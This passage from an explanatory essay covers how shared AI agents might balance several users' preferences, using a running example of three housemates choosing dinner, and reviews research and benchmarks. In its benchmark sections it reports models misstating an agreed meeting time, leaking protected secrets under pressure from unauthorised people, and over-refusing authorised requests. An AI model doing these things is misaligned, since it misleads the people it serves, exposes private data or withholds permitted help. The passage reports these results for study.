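The measure also favours fussy people. Ben gets at least half of his best possible utility from any of the three dishes, so he rarely falls far behind and rarely gets priority. A household might think that Chloe deserves more help because she has fewer good options, or that Ben shouldn't lose out for being easy to feed.

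### Giving more weight to whoever lost out

One of the methods that Stratigi and colleagues propose recalculates everyone's weight before each round. A person's weight is

(1 − *b*) × (1 − average satisfaction so far) + *b* × (highest satisfaction last round − own satisfaction last round),

where *b*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest round counts. The first part helps people who have done badly overall, and the second lets the agent react quickly to one bad evening.

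On the first night everyone counts equally and the agent orders Thai. Ana and Ben are now fully satisfied, so their weights fall to 0 while Chloe's is 0.8, and the second dinner is sushi. That dinner gives Ana a satisfaction of only 0.11. With a *b* of one half, the weights for the third night are 0.67 for Ana, 0.38 for Ben and 0.20 for Chloe, and the agent goes back to Thai. At this value of *b*, it then alternates between Thai and sushi for as long as the scores stay the same. (With a *b* of 0, it sometimes orders Thai twice running.)

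Chloe makes up a third of the household and gets her favourite half the time. Average satisfaction is then 0.56 for Ana, 0.60 for Chloe and 0.75 for Ben. Someone who thinks people should end up about equally satisfied will find this reasonable, but someone who thinks each person should decide an equal share of the dinners will say Chloe has decided too many.

A second method mixes the average score with the score of the least satisfied member. The bigger the gap in satisfaction after the last round, the more that member's score counts. For the housemates, it also alternates between Thai and sushi.

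A third method, Average+, builds a list of items. It starts with the item that has the highest average score, then adds well-liked items that keep disagreement over the whole list as low as possible. It doesn't take earlier rounds into account, and for a list of one item it is the same as averaging. It could therefore help an agent that plans a week's menu, but not one that orders a single dinner each evening.

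Stratigi and colleagues tested the methods on film ratings from MovieLens and book ratings from Goodreads. They formed artificial groups of five and recommended ten new items to each group in each of 15 rounds. In some groups the members stayed the same, and in others one member left after each round and a new one joined. The table gives results for films after the last round. The score is the harmonic mean of group satisfaction and one minus disagreement, so a perfect score is 1.

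| | Fixed group, one dissenter | Changing group, one dissenter | Changing group, two camps | Changing group, all different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.594 | 0.732 | 0.768 | 0.759 |
| Average mixed with least satisfied | 0.650 | 0.748 | 0.762 | 0.752 |
| Individual weights | 0.643 | 0.760 | 0.787 | 0.781 |
| Average+ | 0.640 | 0.756 | 0.787 | 0.784 |

The new methods beat averaging by about 0.05 in the fixed groups. In groups with one dissenter, averaging scored 0.855 in the first round and then fell steadily. Scores declined over time mostly because the system never repeated a film, so the best ones ran out. This problem doesn't arise in a household that can order the same sushi again.

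The system predicted each member's scores from the ratings of similar people, chose films using those predictions, and measured satisfaction using the same predictions. The test shows that the methods can distribute predicted satisfaction more evenly, but it does not show whether real members would have felt better treated.

### Learning the weights

An agent can also learn by trial and error how to adjust the weights. *FAIRO* (Zhao, Taherisadr and Elmalaki, 2023) describes a system that does this for people who share a space or a resource. For each person, the system records how often the chosen setting was close to what they wanted. At each step, it finds the person whose record differs most from the others', whether better or worse, and raises, lowers or keeps that person's weight. Reinforcement learning rewards changes that bring the records closer together and also serve the application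 well.

Zhao and colleagues tried it in three simulations. In the first, three people with different routines shared a heating and cooling system. In the second, three households shared a water supply too small to meet their combined demand. In the third, three learners shared a virtual-reality class, and the system chose when to give them a break and when to turn the headsets on or off. The table shows roughly what share of the time each person or household was satisfied once the system had finished learning.

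| | FAIRO | Averaging | Turn-taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | 0.64, 0.65, 0.64 | 0.45, 0.51, 0.49 | 0.75, 0.79, 0.70 |
| Water | 0.54, 0.54, 0.54 | 0.21, 0.21, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.46, 0.60 |
| Class | 0.64, 0.65, 0.64 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.55 | 0.59, 0.67, 0.58 |

FAIRO gave the most even results in all three tests. In the heating test, however, everyone was satisfied more often under turn-taking, so the household seems to have little reason to prefer FAIRO merely because its three satisfaction rates match. In the other two tests, FAIRO did improve the result for the worst-off person.

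The heating figures somewhat overstate how well turn-taking works. The simulation covered 62.5 days in 15,000 steps, so under turn-taking a new person set the thermostat every six minutes, much faster than a house warms up. People counted as satisfied if the thermostat setting was within 2.5 degrees of what they wanted, whatever the temperature of their room. On a standard index of thermal comfort, the averages barely differed between methods, but comfort fluctuated most under turn-taking. FAIRO needed about 10,000 steps to learn, or six weeks of simulated time.

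Zhao and colleagues report that FAIRO improved fairness by 35% on average. They measured fairness by comparing how often each person had the record closest to everyone else's, so the figure doesn't reflect how satisfied anyone was.

### Multiplying what people have received

The agent can add up the utility each person has received so far and choose dinners that maximise the product of these totals, instead of adjusting weights directly. Over three nights, the best choice for the housemates is two Thai dinners and one sushi. Ana's total is then 19, Ben's is 20 and Chloe's is 14, so the product is 5,320. The product is 3,888 for three Thai dinners and 4,624 for having each dish once.

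Economists call this product Nash welfare. Freeman and colleagues proposed a method that aims to maximise it over a sequence of decisions, according to Lackner and Maly's *Perpetual Voting* (2021). A given gain raises the product more when it goes to someone with a low total, because it is a larger percentage of what that person has. The rule therefore gives people who have fallen behind extra weight, with no need for a separate weighting formula.

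An agent that maximises the product each evening without planning ahead does slightly worse. It orders pizza on the first night, because pizza has the highest product (150, against 144 for Thai). It then orders Thai and sushi, and ends with a product of 4,624 instead of 5,320. The loss matters less over a longer period, because after the first pizza the agent settles into ordering mostly Thai, with sushi on about three nights in ten.

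If the agent plans several dinners at once, it can also let the household choose between fair plans. Sato (2022), in *Enumerating Fair Packages for Group Recommendations*, lists every package of items that is fair by a chosen standard, for example that each member likes at least one item. Finding these packages is hard for big groups but fast for small ones. With three dinners to plan, every menu that includes both Thai and sushi contains everybody's favourite, so two Thai and one sushi would count as just as fair as one Thai and two sushi. The housemates could pick whichever they preferred.

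### Perpetual voting

Perpetual voting, which Martin Lackner introduced in 2020, requires only the options each person finds acceptable, whereas the methods so far require a utility for every dish. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) gives the example of friends who go out together every week. They know what everyone wanted in earlier weeks and what everyone wants now, but not what anyone will want later.

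In one version, called Perpetual PAV, a person who has been satisfied *k* times has a weight of 1/(*k* + 1). Suppose Ana and Ben approve only Thai and Chloe approves only sushi. Thai wins the first night by 2 to 1, which cuts Ana's and Ben's weights to ½ each, so the second night is a tie. If the agent breaks the tie by picking Thai, Ana's and Ben's weights fall to ⅓ each and sushi wins the third night. If it picks sushi, all three weights are ½ and Thai wins the third night. Either way, the housemates have Thai twice and sushi once.

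Proportionality gives each side its preferred outcome in proportion to its size. Chloe gets her choice at every third dinner, rather than at every second dinner as she did under the satisfaction weights. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* studies more general versions of this idea, in which a group with a given percentage of the voters should control the same percentage of the decisions.

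Lackner and Maly examine two other properties that a household might want. One is a limit on dry spells, the number of decisions in a row that can go against the same person. The other is that decisions on which everyone agrees don't affect the rest. Perpetual PAV has neither. Suppose the housemates first spend 20 evenings on a dish they all like, which leaves each with a weight of 1/21. If Ana and Ben then start wanting Thai while Chloe wants sushi, she loses 21 times in a row before sushi ties with Thai. Without the 20 evenings of agreement, she would lose only once before the tie.

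The Perpetual Reset rule adds 1 to a person's weight whenever they lose and sets it back to 1 when they win. In a group of *n* people, nobody can lose more than 2*n* − 3 times in a row, which is three times for three housemates and 17 for a team of ten. The rule isn't proportional, and decisions everyone agrees on still affect later ones.

Lackner and Maly prove that if weights depend only on how often someone has won, or only on how often they have lost, a rule can have at most one of the three properties. A rule called Perpetual Consensus has all three, but its weights are harder to calculate and explain. It may be worth giving up a property for a rule simple enough that the housemates can understand its decisions.

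### How long a bad dinner should count

In the satisfaction averages above, a dinner from last year counts as much as yesterday's. In 2006, Judith Masthoff and Albert Gatt instead modelled satisfaction as a feeling that fades. In a simplified version of their model, a person's new satisfaction is (*t* + *δs*)/(1 + *δ*), where *t* is their satisfaction with tonight's choice, *s* is their previous satisfaction, and *δ* runs from 0 for no memory to 1 for full memory. With a *δ* of ½, Chloe ends at 0.73 if the agent orders Thai, Thai and then sushi, but at 0.29 if the sushi comes first. An agent could therefore improve how people feel at the end just by reordering the same dinners.

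It should not necessarily do so. Chloe has eaten the same food in both cases, and a household that cares about what people received may not want a cheerful last evening to make up for a bad week. An agent that acts only on current feelings would also favour people who hold grudges over people who forgive quickly.

Masthoff and Gatt also asked people to imagine watching television with someone who loved or hated the programme. People expected the other person's reaction to affect their own enjoyment, and more so if they were close to that person or looked up to them. If Ana and Ben are sensitive to Chloe's mood and she isn't very sensitive to theirs, a Thai dinner is worth less than the sum of 19, because her misery reduces their enjoyment.

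An agent can adapt better to changing tastes if older entries in each person's record gradually count for less. If Chloe comes to like Thai food, a permanent record of fifty curries she disliked would keep giving her extra weight for a problem that no longer exists. FAIRO does this to some extent because it rescales each record after every step, which gradually shrinks the older entries.

People also move in and out. Under Perpetual PAV, a newcomer starts with a weight of 1, and so counts as much as 21 housemates who have each been satisfied 20 times. In the tests by Stratigi and colleagues, the method that mixes averaging with the least satisfied member's score had a similar problem. New members had no past satisfaction, so the method gave the maximum weight to whoever was worst off, and it did slightly worse than plain averaging in two of the three kinds of changing film group. A simple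 fix would be to start newcomers at the average satisfaction of the current members, so that they aren't compensated for decisions made before they joined.

If Chloe goes on holiday for a week and the agent counts the dinners she misses as losses, she gets priority in choosing the next few dinners when she returns. If it doesn't count them, the others can use her absence to have what she dislikes. That seems sensible for dinner but less so for choosing a sofa. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* proposes having a model vote for absent people, which is more useful for decisions that will still affect them when they return.

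### A record made of estimates

Perpetual voting assumes that people state which options they approve, but a shared agent usually has to infer both what people want and how satisfied they were with earlier decisions. A consistent error in either estimate adds up with each decision.

Suppose Chloe has been politely finishing her curries, so the agent thinks Thai is worth 6 to her when it is really worth 2. If the agent maximises the product of people's totals, it will now order Thai every night, because Chloe appears to be doing reasonably well. After thirty dinners it has credited her with 180 points, but she has received only 60. The rule would have protected her if her scores had been right. The agent's record doesn't reveal the mistake because the agent uses the same wrong score to choose the dinner and to judge how it went.

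The agent is especially likely to overestimate the satisfaction of people who reveal little about themselves. With only ten observations of Chloe, the cautious estimates described earlier put Thai at 3.5 and sushi at 7.5, instead of 2 and 10, so her satisfaction with a Thai dinner appears to be 0.47.

It would help if the agent occasionally asked Chloe a direct question, such as "Has dinner been working for you this month?" Her answer would give the agent evidence that doesn't depend on its estimates of her tastes, though the question also gives her an obvious opportunity to exaggerate.

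### Earning credit dishonestly

If the agent gives extra weight to people who lost earlier decisions, people have a reason to pretend they lost. Suppose the agent uses the individual weights described above, with a *b* of one half, and has ordered Thai and then sushi. Chloe enjoyed the sushi but tells the agent it arrived warm and spoiled her evening. If the agent lowers her satisfaction for that night to 0.2 and leaves her score for sushi at 10, it orders sushi again on the third night, when it would otherwise have ordered Thai.

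She has to choose her complaints carefully. If she complains about sushi, the agent may conclude that she doesn't like it much and lower her score for it, and she could get less of it. Complaining about pizza is safer, because it raises her weight and also makes the agent less likely to order a dish she rates at only 5.

Chloe can also gain by hiding what she likes. Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023), in *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, study people who pretend to oppose an option that will win anyway. Suppose all three housemates want pizza on the first night, and after that Ana and Ben want Thai while Chloe wants sushi. Under Perpetual PAV, if Chloe honestly approves the pizza, the household has two Thai dinners before sushi ties with Thai. If she pretends not to want pizza, the household still orders it, but she is recorded as having lost, so sushi ties the next night.

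Lackner and colleagues consider two broad families of rules, which include Perpetual PAV and rules that focus on the worst-off person. They prove that people can benefit from free-riding under every rule in these families except the one that maximises total satisfaction. That rule decides each issue separately, so nobody gains by pretending to lose. However, it also allows a fixed majority to win every time. A household that wants to make up for past losses therefore has to accept some risk that people will fake them.

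Free-riding can also backfire when the agent makes decisions one at a time. In one example, five people make five decisions under a rule that always tries to help the least satisfied person. One voter gets what she wants three times by being honest throughout. If she instead pretends to oppose the unanimous choice in the second decision, her apparent loss wins her the third, but this changes who is least satisfied afterwards, and she loses the fourth and fifth. She then gets what she wants only twice.

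To know whether lying will help her, Chloe would need everyone's preferences on all the later decisions. Even with that information, Lackner and colleagues prove that working this out is computationally hard for a large class of rules, although a computer could easily do it for three housemates and a few dinners. In their simulations, free-riding helped more often than it hurt, but the risk of harm was significant. Chloe doesn't know next month's menus, so lying would be a gamble with decent odds.

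An agent that infers preferences can make the same mistake even when nobody is lying. If Chloe likes the pizza but doesn't say so, and the agent counts people as satisfied only when they show enthusiasm, it will give her credit for a loss she never had. If the agent instead counts silence as satisfaction, it will give her no credit when she dislikes the pizza and says nothing.

### Shifting priority to whoever predicted correctly

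The methods above change people's weights according to how well past choices served them. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that weights may also have to change when users disagree about facts. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, though neither cares about the colour.

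If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. Suppose they instead tell it to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, and so does Bob, so both prefer this to splitting. But a robot that gives Alice and Bob fixed weights can't carry it out, because it would ignore the colour. With equal weights, for example, it would always split the cake, since two halves are worth 40 in total and a whole cake is worth 30.

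Critch and Russell prove a general version of this. They call a policy Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one person, by that person's own expectations, without being worse for another. Such a policy must at each step maximise

*w*₁P₁E₁ + *w*₂P₂E₂.

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the initial weights, P₁ is the probability that the first person's original beliefs assigned to what the agent has since observed, and E₁ is the utility that person would now expect from an action. P₂ and E₂ are the same for the second person. The agent therefore judges each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs, and gives more weight to people whose beliefs predicted the observations better.

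A Pareto-optimal policy maximises some fixed weighted sum of the utilities that each person expects from it before anything has happened. Alice thinks the cake is likely to be red, so her expected utility depends mostly on what the robot does with a red cake, while Bob's depends mostly on what it does with a green one. When the robot plans what to do with a red cake, it therefore multiplies Alice's utility by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, the probabilities they each gave to red. If everyone has the same beliefs, these probabilities are equal and the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

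The shift can be large. Suppose Ana thinks each day has an 80% chance of rain, Chloe thinks 40%, and they start with equal weights. After three rainy days, Ana would have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times Chloe's weight, while after three dry days Chloe would have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times Ana's. The new weights apply to every later decision, including dinner. They also don't depend on who has lost out so far, so Chloe could lose out on dinner for a month, eating curry each night, and still lose influence because it rained.

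### Would they still call it fair?

One argument for the arrangement's fairness is that everyone agreed to it. Alice and Bob each expected to do better, each knew what the other believed, and the robot did what they asked. People accept the results of ordinary bets for the same reasons, and someone who wants to call off a bet only after losing it has a weak complaint.

However, Alice and Bob could both expect 27 only because they disagreed. Whatever the colour, the bet produces 30 points of utility in total, while splitting the cake produces 40. Anyone who used the same probabilities for both of them would conclude that the bet made them worse off on average. The economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, because people support the same plan for reasons that can't all be correct. A parent whose two children proposed the cake bet might well refuse to enforce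 it.

Chloe's dinners also matter as much to her after she loses a bet on a wrong forecast as they did before. A bet over one cake ends quickly, but having less weight in a household agent's decisions could affect her for years. Critch and Russell say that making such bets explicit could lead to more attractive contracts, provided people are still willing to keep to them after the bets are settled. They also note that the people an agent serves usually keep some control over it, which their model leaves out. If Chloe can leave the group or switch the agent off, a deal she no longer accepts may not last.

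The theorem also assumes that the users know each other's beliefs and have nothing more to learn from them. If Ana had checked the weather forecast and Chloe hadn't, the agent would be rewarding Ana for keeping information to herself. Few users would realise that they had agreed to a bet. A household agent would also have to infer people's beliefs as well as their tastes, and it might mistake a joke about the weather for a sincere prediction.

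A developer can avoid these bets by having the agent use one set of probabilities for everybody. The weights then don't depend on who predicted what, and the agent splits the cake. It passes up a bet that Alice and Bob would both have preferred beforehand, but once they have seen the cake, only the winner would wish the agent had taken the bet.

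## How language-model agents handle several users

Most of the methods described so far require the agent to keep a separate estimate of each person's preferences, and some also require separate weights or a satisfaction record. The language models in today's shared agents keep none of these unless a developer adds them. Companies designed the models to help one person at a time, and the conversation format and usual training reflect that.

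### Three people in one user role

A language model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. Normally one role holds the developer's instructions, another holds what the user writes, and a third holds the model's replies. If Ana, Ben and Chloe share a chat, the software usually puts all their messages into the user role and adds their names. The model can read the names, but the format doesn't mark each of them as a separate person with their own wishes, permissions and secrets. None of the interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested offered separate roles for different end users.

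Training has the same limitation. Developers first show the model prompts with good responses and adjust it to make those responses more likely, which teaches it to give one best answer to each prompt. Then they collect people's comparisons of replies and fit a reward, a single number *r* for how good a reply is, by maximising the average of

log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)).

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*⁺ is the reply someone preferred, *y*⁻ is the one they rejected, and σ(*z*) is 1/(1 + e^−*z*). This is the noisy-choice model for two options, with a β of 1 and the reward in place of one person's utility. The developer fits one reward to everybody's comparisons, so the reward doesn't record who wanted what, as with a shared login. A model trained this way gets little practice in choosing between two people in the same conversation when it can't satisfy both.

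### Following a stated order of priority

Models may still handle groups of users well, since they can read names and follow instructions about who is in charge. To test this, Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, Muses-Bench, and ran 26 models on three tasks set in workplaces with simulated staff. The table shows scores out of 100 for six of the models.

| | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Serving authorised people | Scheduling meetings |
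|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

In the first task, between two and ten people send requests at once. For example, a chief executive might tell the agent to halt work on a new product while an engineer asks it to carry on. Each person has a level of authority, and when requests conflict, the agent should follow the person with the higher level. The first column gives the model's F1 score for accepting the right requests. This is twice the number of correctly accepted requests, divided by the sum of the number the model accepted and the number it should have accepted. If three requests are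 valid and the model accepts those three plus one other, it scores 6/7, or about 86 out of 100.

The second column is the share of checkable requirements, such as a word limit, that the model's response met. Models can be good at choosing requests but poor at carrying them out, or the reverse. Qwen3-4B scored 83.8 for choosing and 57.9 for carrying out, while Grok 3 Mini scored 68.2 and 88.4.

Nearly all models did worse at carrying out conflicting requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62%, GPT-5.6 Sol from 94.2% to 86.8%, and GLM-5.3 only from 94.2% to 91.2%.

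Conflict may not explain all of this fall. Yang and colleagues reran the task on four models with only one person in each scenario, keeping the person with the highest authority in the conflicting ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still scored 87% on requests from the harmonious scenarios and 67% on requests from the conflicting ones, so the conflicting scenarios' requests seem to be harder even without the conflict. GPT-5.2 showed a similar but smaller gap. Conflict mattered more for the two weaker models. Removing the other people raised GPT-4o mini's score on the conflicting scenarios by 5.8 points and Qwen3-30B's by 11.

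Spelling out the rules more carefully did not reliably help. Giving the models a register of everyone's identity and authority, along with a procedure for settling conflicts, raised Qwen3-30B's score by 7.3 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 5.8. The other two models showed no clear change. A developer who writes a household's rules into an agent's instructions should therefore check how those rules affect the particular model.

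Prior assumptions about who is in charge may also affect how models behave. In another version of the task, the most junior job title carried the highest authority, and the models were told that authority depended on who owned the task. Three of the four models did as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points. A household agent could similarly defer to a parent on a decision the family has left to a teenager.

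### Finding a time that suits everyone

The meeting task is closer to the housemates' problem. Everyone counts equally, and the agent must find a time that every required person can attend. People state their availability at the start in half of the 216 scenarios, and withhold some of it until the agent asks in the other half.

GLM-5.3 did best, with a valid time in 80.1% of cases. Its success rate was 85.2% when people disclosed everything and 75.0% when they disclosed only some information. Most other models also did worse with partial disclosure. Llama 3 70B, one of the weaker models, often settled on a time before asking for the missing information. In one transcript, an attendee said he could come only at 11:00 or 14:00, but the model wrote that everyone had agreed on 10:30 and told him that this time took his constraints into account.

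Agents seem to have more trouble keeping track of several people than dealing with missing information. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with the same participants and calendars, but had one organiser speak for everyone. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points in the four models they tried. GPT-5.2 went from 63% to 94% when everyone's availability was provided from the start. Success also fell as groups grew from two people towards twenty.

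The absolute figures depend on the simulated staff. When a weaker language model played them, success fell by 3 to 28 points, because that model followed its negotiating instructions less reliably. Real colleagues might be easier or harder to deal with. The 26 models don't include the newest ones from the largest companies, which may do better.

### Weights that somebody else has set

Yang and colleagues describe the agent's goal with the same formula as in the first section, a weighted sum of people's utilities subject to limits on what the agent may do, but Muses-Bench fixes the weights, utilities and limits in advance. Rank determines the outcome of the first task, a list of authorised people determines who may see a secret in the second, and everyone has equal weight in the third. The agent never has to infer from Chloe's orders how much she dislikes Thai food, or decide whether her preferences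 should count for more after a month of curries.

So the benchmark measures how well models obey a stated policy. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the aggregation of preferences with varying weights to future work. A model could score 100 on all three tasks and still choose a poor dinner for three people whose tastes it had to infer. The tasks also don't test the researchers' hypothesis about assertive wording.

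They also warn against copying the benchmark's hierarchy. They think real authority should come from an explicit policy based on things like ownership, delegation or consent, and that people should be able to contest the agent's decision.

### Arithmetic on a table of ratings

A language model may apply an aggregation rule incorrectly even if the developer has chosen the rule and the agent has a score for every person and dish. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) tested this in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, using 1,000 invented groups of two, four or eight people with random ratings for 5 to 50 items. They described one of four rules to the model and asked which item it would pick. The four models they tested had 7 to 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

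Phi-4 did best, answering correctly 83% of the time, followed by Mistral at 73% and Llama and Gemma at 56% each. When several items tied, naming any one of them counted as correct, which favoured Mistral's longer lists. Phi-4 was nearly perfect up to 80 ratings, but every model got worse from 100 ratings onwards. With eight people and 50 items, Phi-4 was right only 40% of the time.

The table below shows how Phi-4 did with 50 items when the researchers changed the prompt.

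| | 100 ratings | 200 ratings | 400 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings listed by item | 74% | 53% | 40% |
| Ratings listed by person | 59% | 24% | 16% |
| Listed by item, with three worked examples | 93% | 92% | 71% |

Three worked examples helped a great deal. Asking the model to explain its recommendation made almost no difference, and replacing the anonymous items with film titles didn't help either.

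The three housemates' ratings of three dishes make only nine ratings, which should be easy to handle. But a delivery app with 40 dishes would bring that to 120, and an agent's memory might well keep a separate note on each person, the arrangement that worked worst. Least misery, the rule that would protect Chloe, was also the hardest to apply, with 58% accuracy across the four models compared with 82% for most pleasure.

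Larger or newer models may do much better on the same tables. A language model could instead estimate the scores and leave the calculation to a few lines of ordinary code, which would apply any of these rules correctly every time. Waterschoot and colleagues used such code to mark the models' answers. Someone would still have to choose the rule, or train a model to choose it, as in the restaurant study described earlier.

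### Dividing the work between agents

People rarely write their requests as a table. Lee, Choi and Mutlu (2025), in *MAP*, gave their system documents containing the schedules and preferences of three invented people. The three scenarios were booking meeting rooms, planning a care robot's day, and setting the temperature of a shared home. Each scenario had 60 rules in total, which produced 12 conflicts between people.

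The researchers first tried a single agent based on GPT-4. It took account of only about half of the rules, and in its worst scenario it resolved about 30% of the conflicts. In one typical error, it failed to notice that several people wanted the same room at noon on Friday. Much of its apparent poor judgement came from missing conflicts like this one.

The paper's own system splits the job between three agents. A planner receives the request and passes it to a second agent, which breaks it into small questions, such as what one person's schedule is. A third agent searches the documents for each answer. The second agent collects the answers, and the planner then writes the plan, settles the conflicts and, if asked, summarises the rules it used. This system did considerably better than the single agent in all three scenarios. The comparison doesn't show whether the gain requires several agents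 or just a more thorough search.

The preferences were again explicit, and the researchers decided in advance how to settle conflicts. The care robot, for instance, prioritised residents in alphabetical order. That rule is easy to check, but among the housemates it would always favour Ana over Chloe.

Twelve people then tried the system, each planning for invented groups. Ten thought AI was suited to finding and resolving conflicts, because keeping track of everyone's wishes is tiring. But one participant complained that the system sometimes put their preferences over a roommate's and sometimes put the roommate's first, which made its behavior hard to plan around. Participants wanted to see which rules the system had considered and which it had missed. If a shared agent showed this, Chloe could see that it had overlooked her request, which she couldn't tell from the dinner alone.

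### Secrets that show in the choice

An agent that talks to each person separately can learn things that would improve the group's choice but that the others shouldn't know. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's new guidance for its models. A user who has mentioned a pregnancy in another chat asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. Under the guidance, ChatGPT should leave the pregnancy out of the message.

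An agent that keeps a secret out of its messages may still reveal it through its actions. Suppose the housemates usually have sushi on Fridays, and Chloe tells the agent privately that she is pregnant and avoiding raw fish. If the agent says nothing to the others but starts ordering pizza instead, they might guess why.

The agent's food orders can reveal Chloe's pregnancy to Ana even if the agent never mentions it. Ana might at first think there is a 2% chance that Chloe is pregnant. If the agent would always skip sushi in that case, and otherwise skips it one Friday in ten, Bayes' rule raises her estimate to 17% after the first pizza, 67% after the second and 95% after the third. The real figures would be lower, since Ana can think of other explanations, such as Chloe getting tired of sushi.

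Yang and colleagues' formula has the same problem. Private information can affect how good each action is for a person, but the agent must not reveal that information. These requirements conflict when the best action depends on private information, because anyone who sees the action learns something about that information.

The agent could ignore what Chloe said and keep ordering sushi, which protects her secret but gives her a dinner she won't eat. It could also make a habit of tossing a coin each Friday and skipping sushi on heads, so that a later change would be harder to notice. Three pizzas in a row would then raise Ana's suspicion only to 14%, but Chloe would lose about half of her sushi dinners in ordinary months.

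Asking Chloe is probably better, because she knows what Ana already suspects and how much it would matter if Ana found out. The agent could tell her privately that it can switch Fridays to pizza, but that the others may wonder why. She might agree, ask for cooked sushi, or tell the others that she feels like pizza. The agent also needs an honest answer ready for when Ana asks about the change. It could decline to discuss other people's reasons, which gives less away if it does so for every dinner.

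Muses-Bench tests a simpler kind of leak, in which the agent hands over the secret or grants access to it. Each of its 216 scenarios has a protected resource, such as a salary database, and a list of people who may see it. Other people try to get access by claiming to be authorised, applying pressure or playing a role. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised people whom the agent keeps out, and a second score measures how often authorised people get what they ask for.

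Privacy scores generally fell as conversations went on. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score fell from 97 in the first round to 82 by the fifth and then stayed there. Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 98.6 in its first reply to 77.8 in its last, by which point it had leaked something in 36% of conversations. In one transcript, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to open a vault and then revealed the secret session ID while insisting that access to the vault was prohibited.

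Some models protect privacy by refusing too many requests. GPT-5.2 scored 100 for privacy in every round, but authorised people got what they asked for only about 61% of the time. A household agent like this would keep Chloe's pregnancy from Ana, but it might also refuse to tell Chloe when her own midwife appointment is.

The presence of other people had opposite effects on different models. Yang and colleagues reran the conversations with only one person talking to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell by 6.6 points over the conversation, compared with 20.2 when others were present. GPT-5.2, which leaked nothing in a group, leaked in 32% of conversations when it was alone with the attacker. The researchers think hearing from legitimate users had reminded it of the policy. A test with one user therefore can't show how well a shared agent will keep secrets.

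Because instructions alone are unreliable, Yang and colleagues recommend checking permissions outside the model. If software withholds the salary database from the model during an engineer's session, the model can't leak it in that session. This works less well for Chloe's secret, because the agent has to use it to choose a dinner she can eat.

### What the developers' rules settle

AI companies publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. Anthropic uses its own, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), directly in training Claude. The document discusses how Claude should balance helpfulness to three kinds of "principal": Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. Ana, Ben and Chloe are all end users, so these categories don't determine whether they should have Thai or sushi.

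OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. The Spec uses a chain of command to resolve conflicts between instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. In an earlier explanation, OpenAI wrote that it wants models to follow this chain even when some people might disagree with the result in a particular case.

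The chain ranks developers above users, so it determines what the agent should do if Ana asks for something the developer has forbidden. It doesn't rank Ana and Chloe relative to each other, because they are at the same level. Acting with care, one of the Spec's five values, includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected. The agent therefore has a reason to consider Chloe when Ana is the one typing, but this value doesn't determine how much weight to give her.

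Users can explicitly override some of the default principles in OpenAI's Model Spec. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, these defaults now include one about controlling and communicating side effects. When an agent has only one user, the person who turns off such a default often bears the consequences, but in a shared household, Ana could turn it off and Chloe could get an unwelcome surprise. A developer would have to decide whether one person's override applies to everybody.

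The revised Spec also has new guidance on inferred preferences. Models should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what someone wants but, as Mowshowitz summarises it, they shouldn't overgeneralise, override the details of a request or give away private information. Where possible, they should use what they know silently or naturally. That is sensible advice for one user, but silently taking account of Chloe's pregnancy would make Ana suspicious.

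OpenAI also warns its models against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. They may help a person reflect, but shouldn't treat a prediction of what the person might eventually decide as a decision already made. The passage is mainly about a user who might come to regret a request, such as one to send an angry email. In the housemates' case, the same reasoning would favour showing Chloe her predicted vote first, rather than entering it as if she had cast it.

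These documents describe what the companies aim for. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

The company that builds a household agent can supply the missing rules, because Anthropic's operators and OpenAI's developers both rank between the model's maker and its users in authority. It could tell the agent to let the housemates take turns choosing dinner, to let whoever pays set the budget, and to ask before acting on anything it learned in private. It could also let the housemates choose these rules themselves. If it does neither, the model has to settle their disagreements using whatever behavior it learned in training to serve one person.
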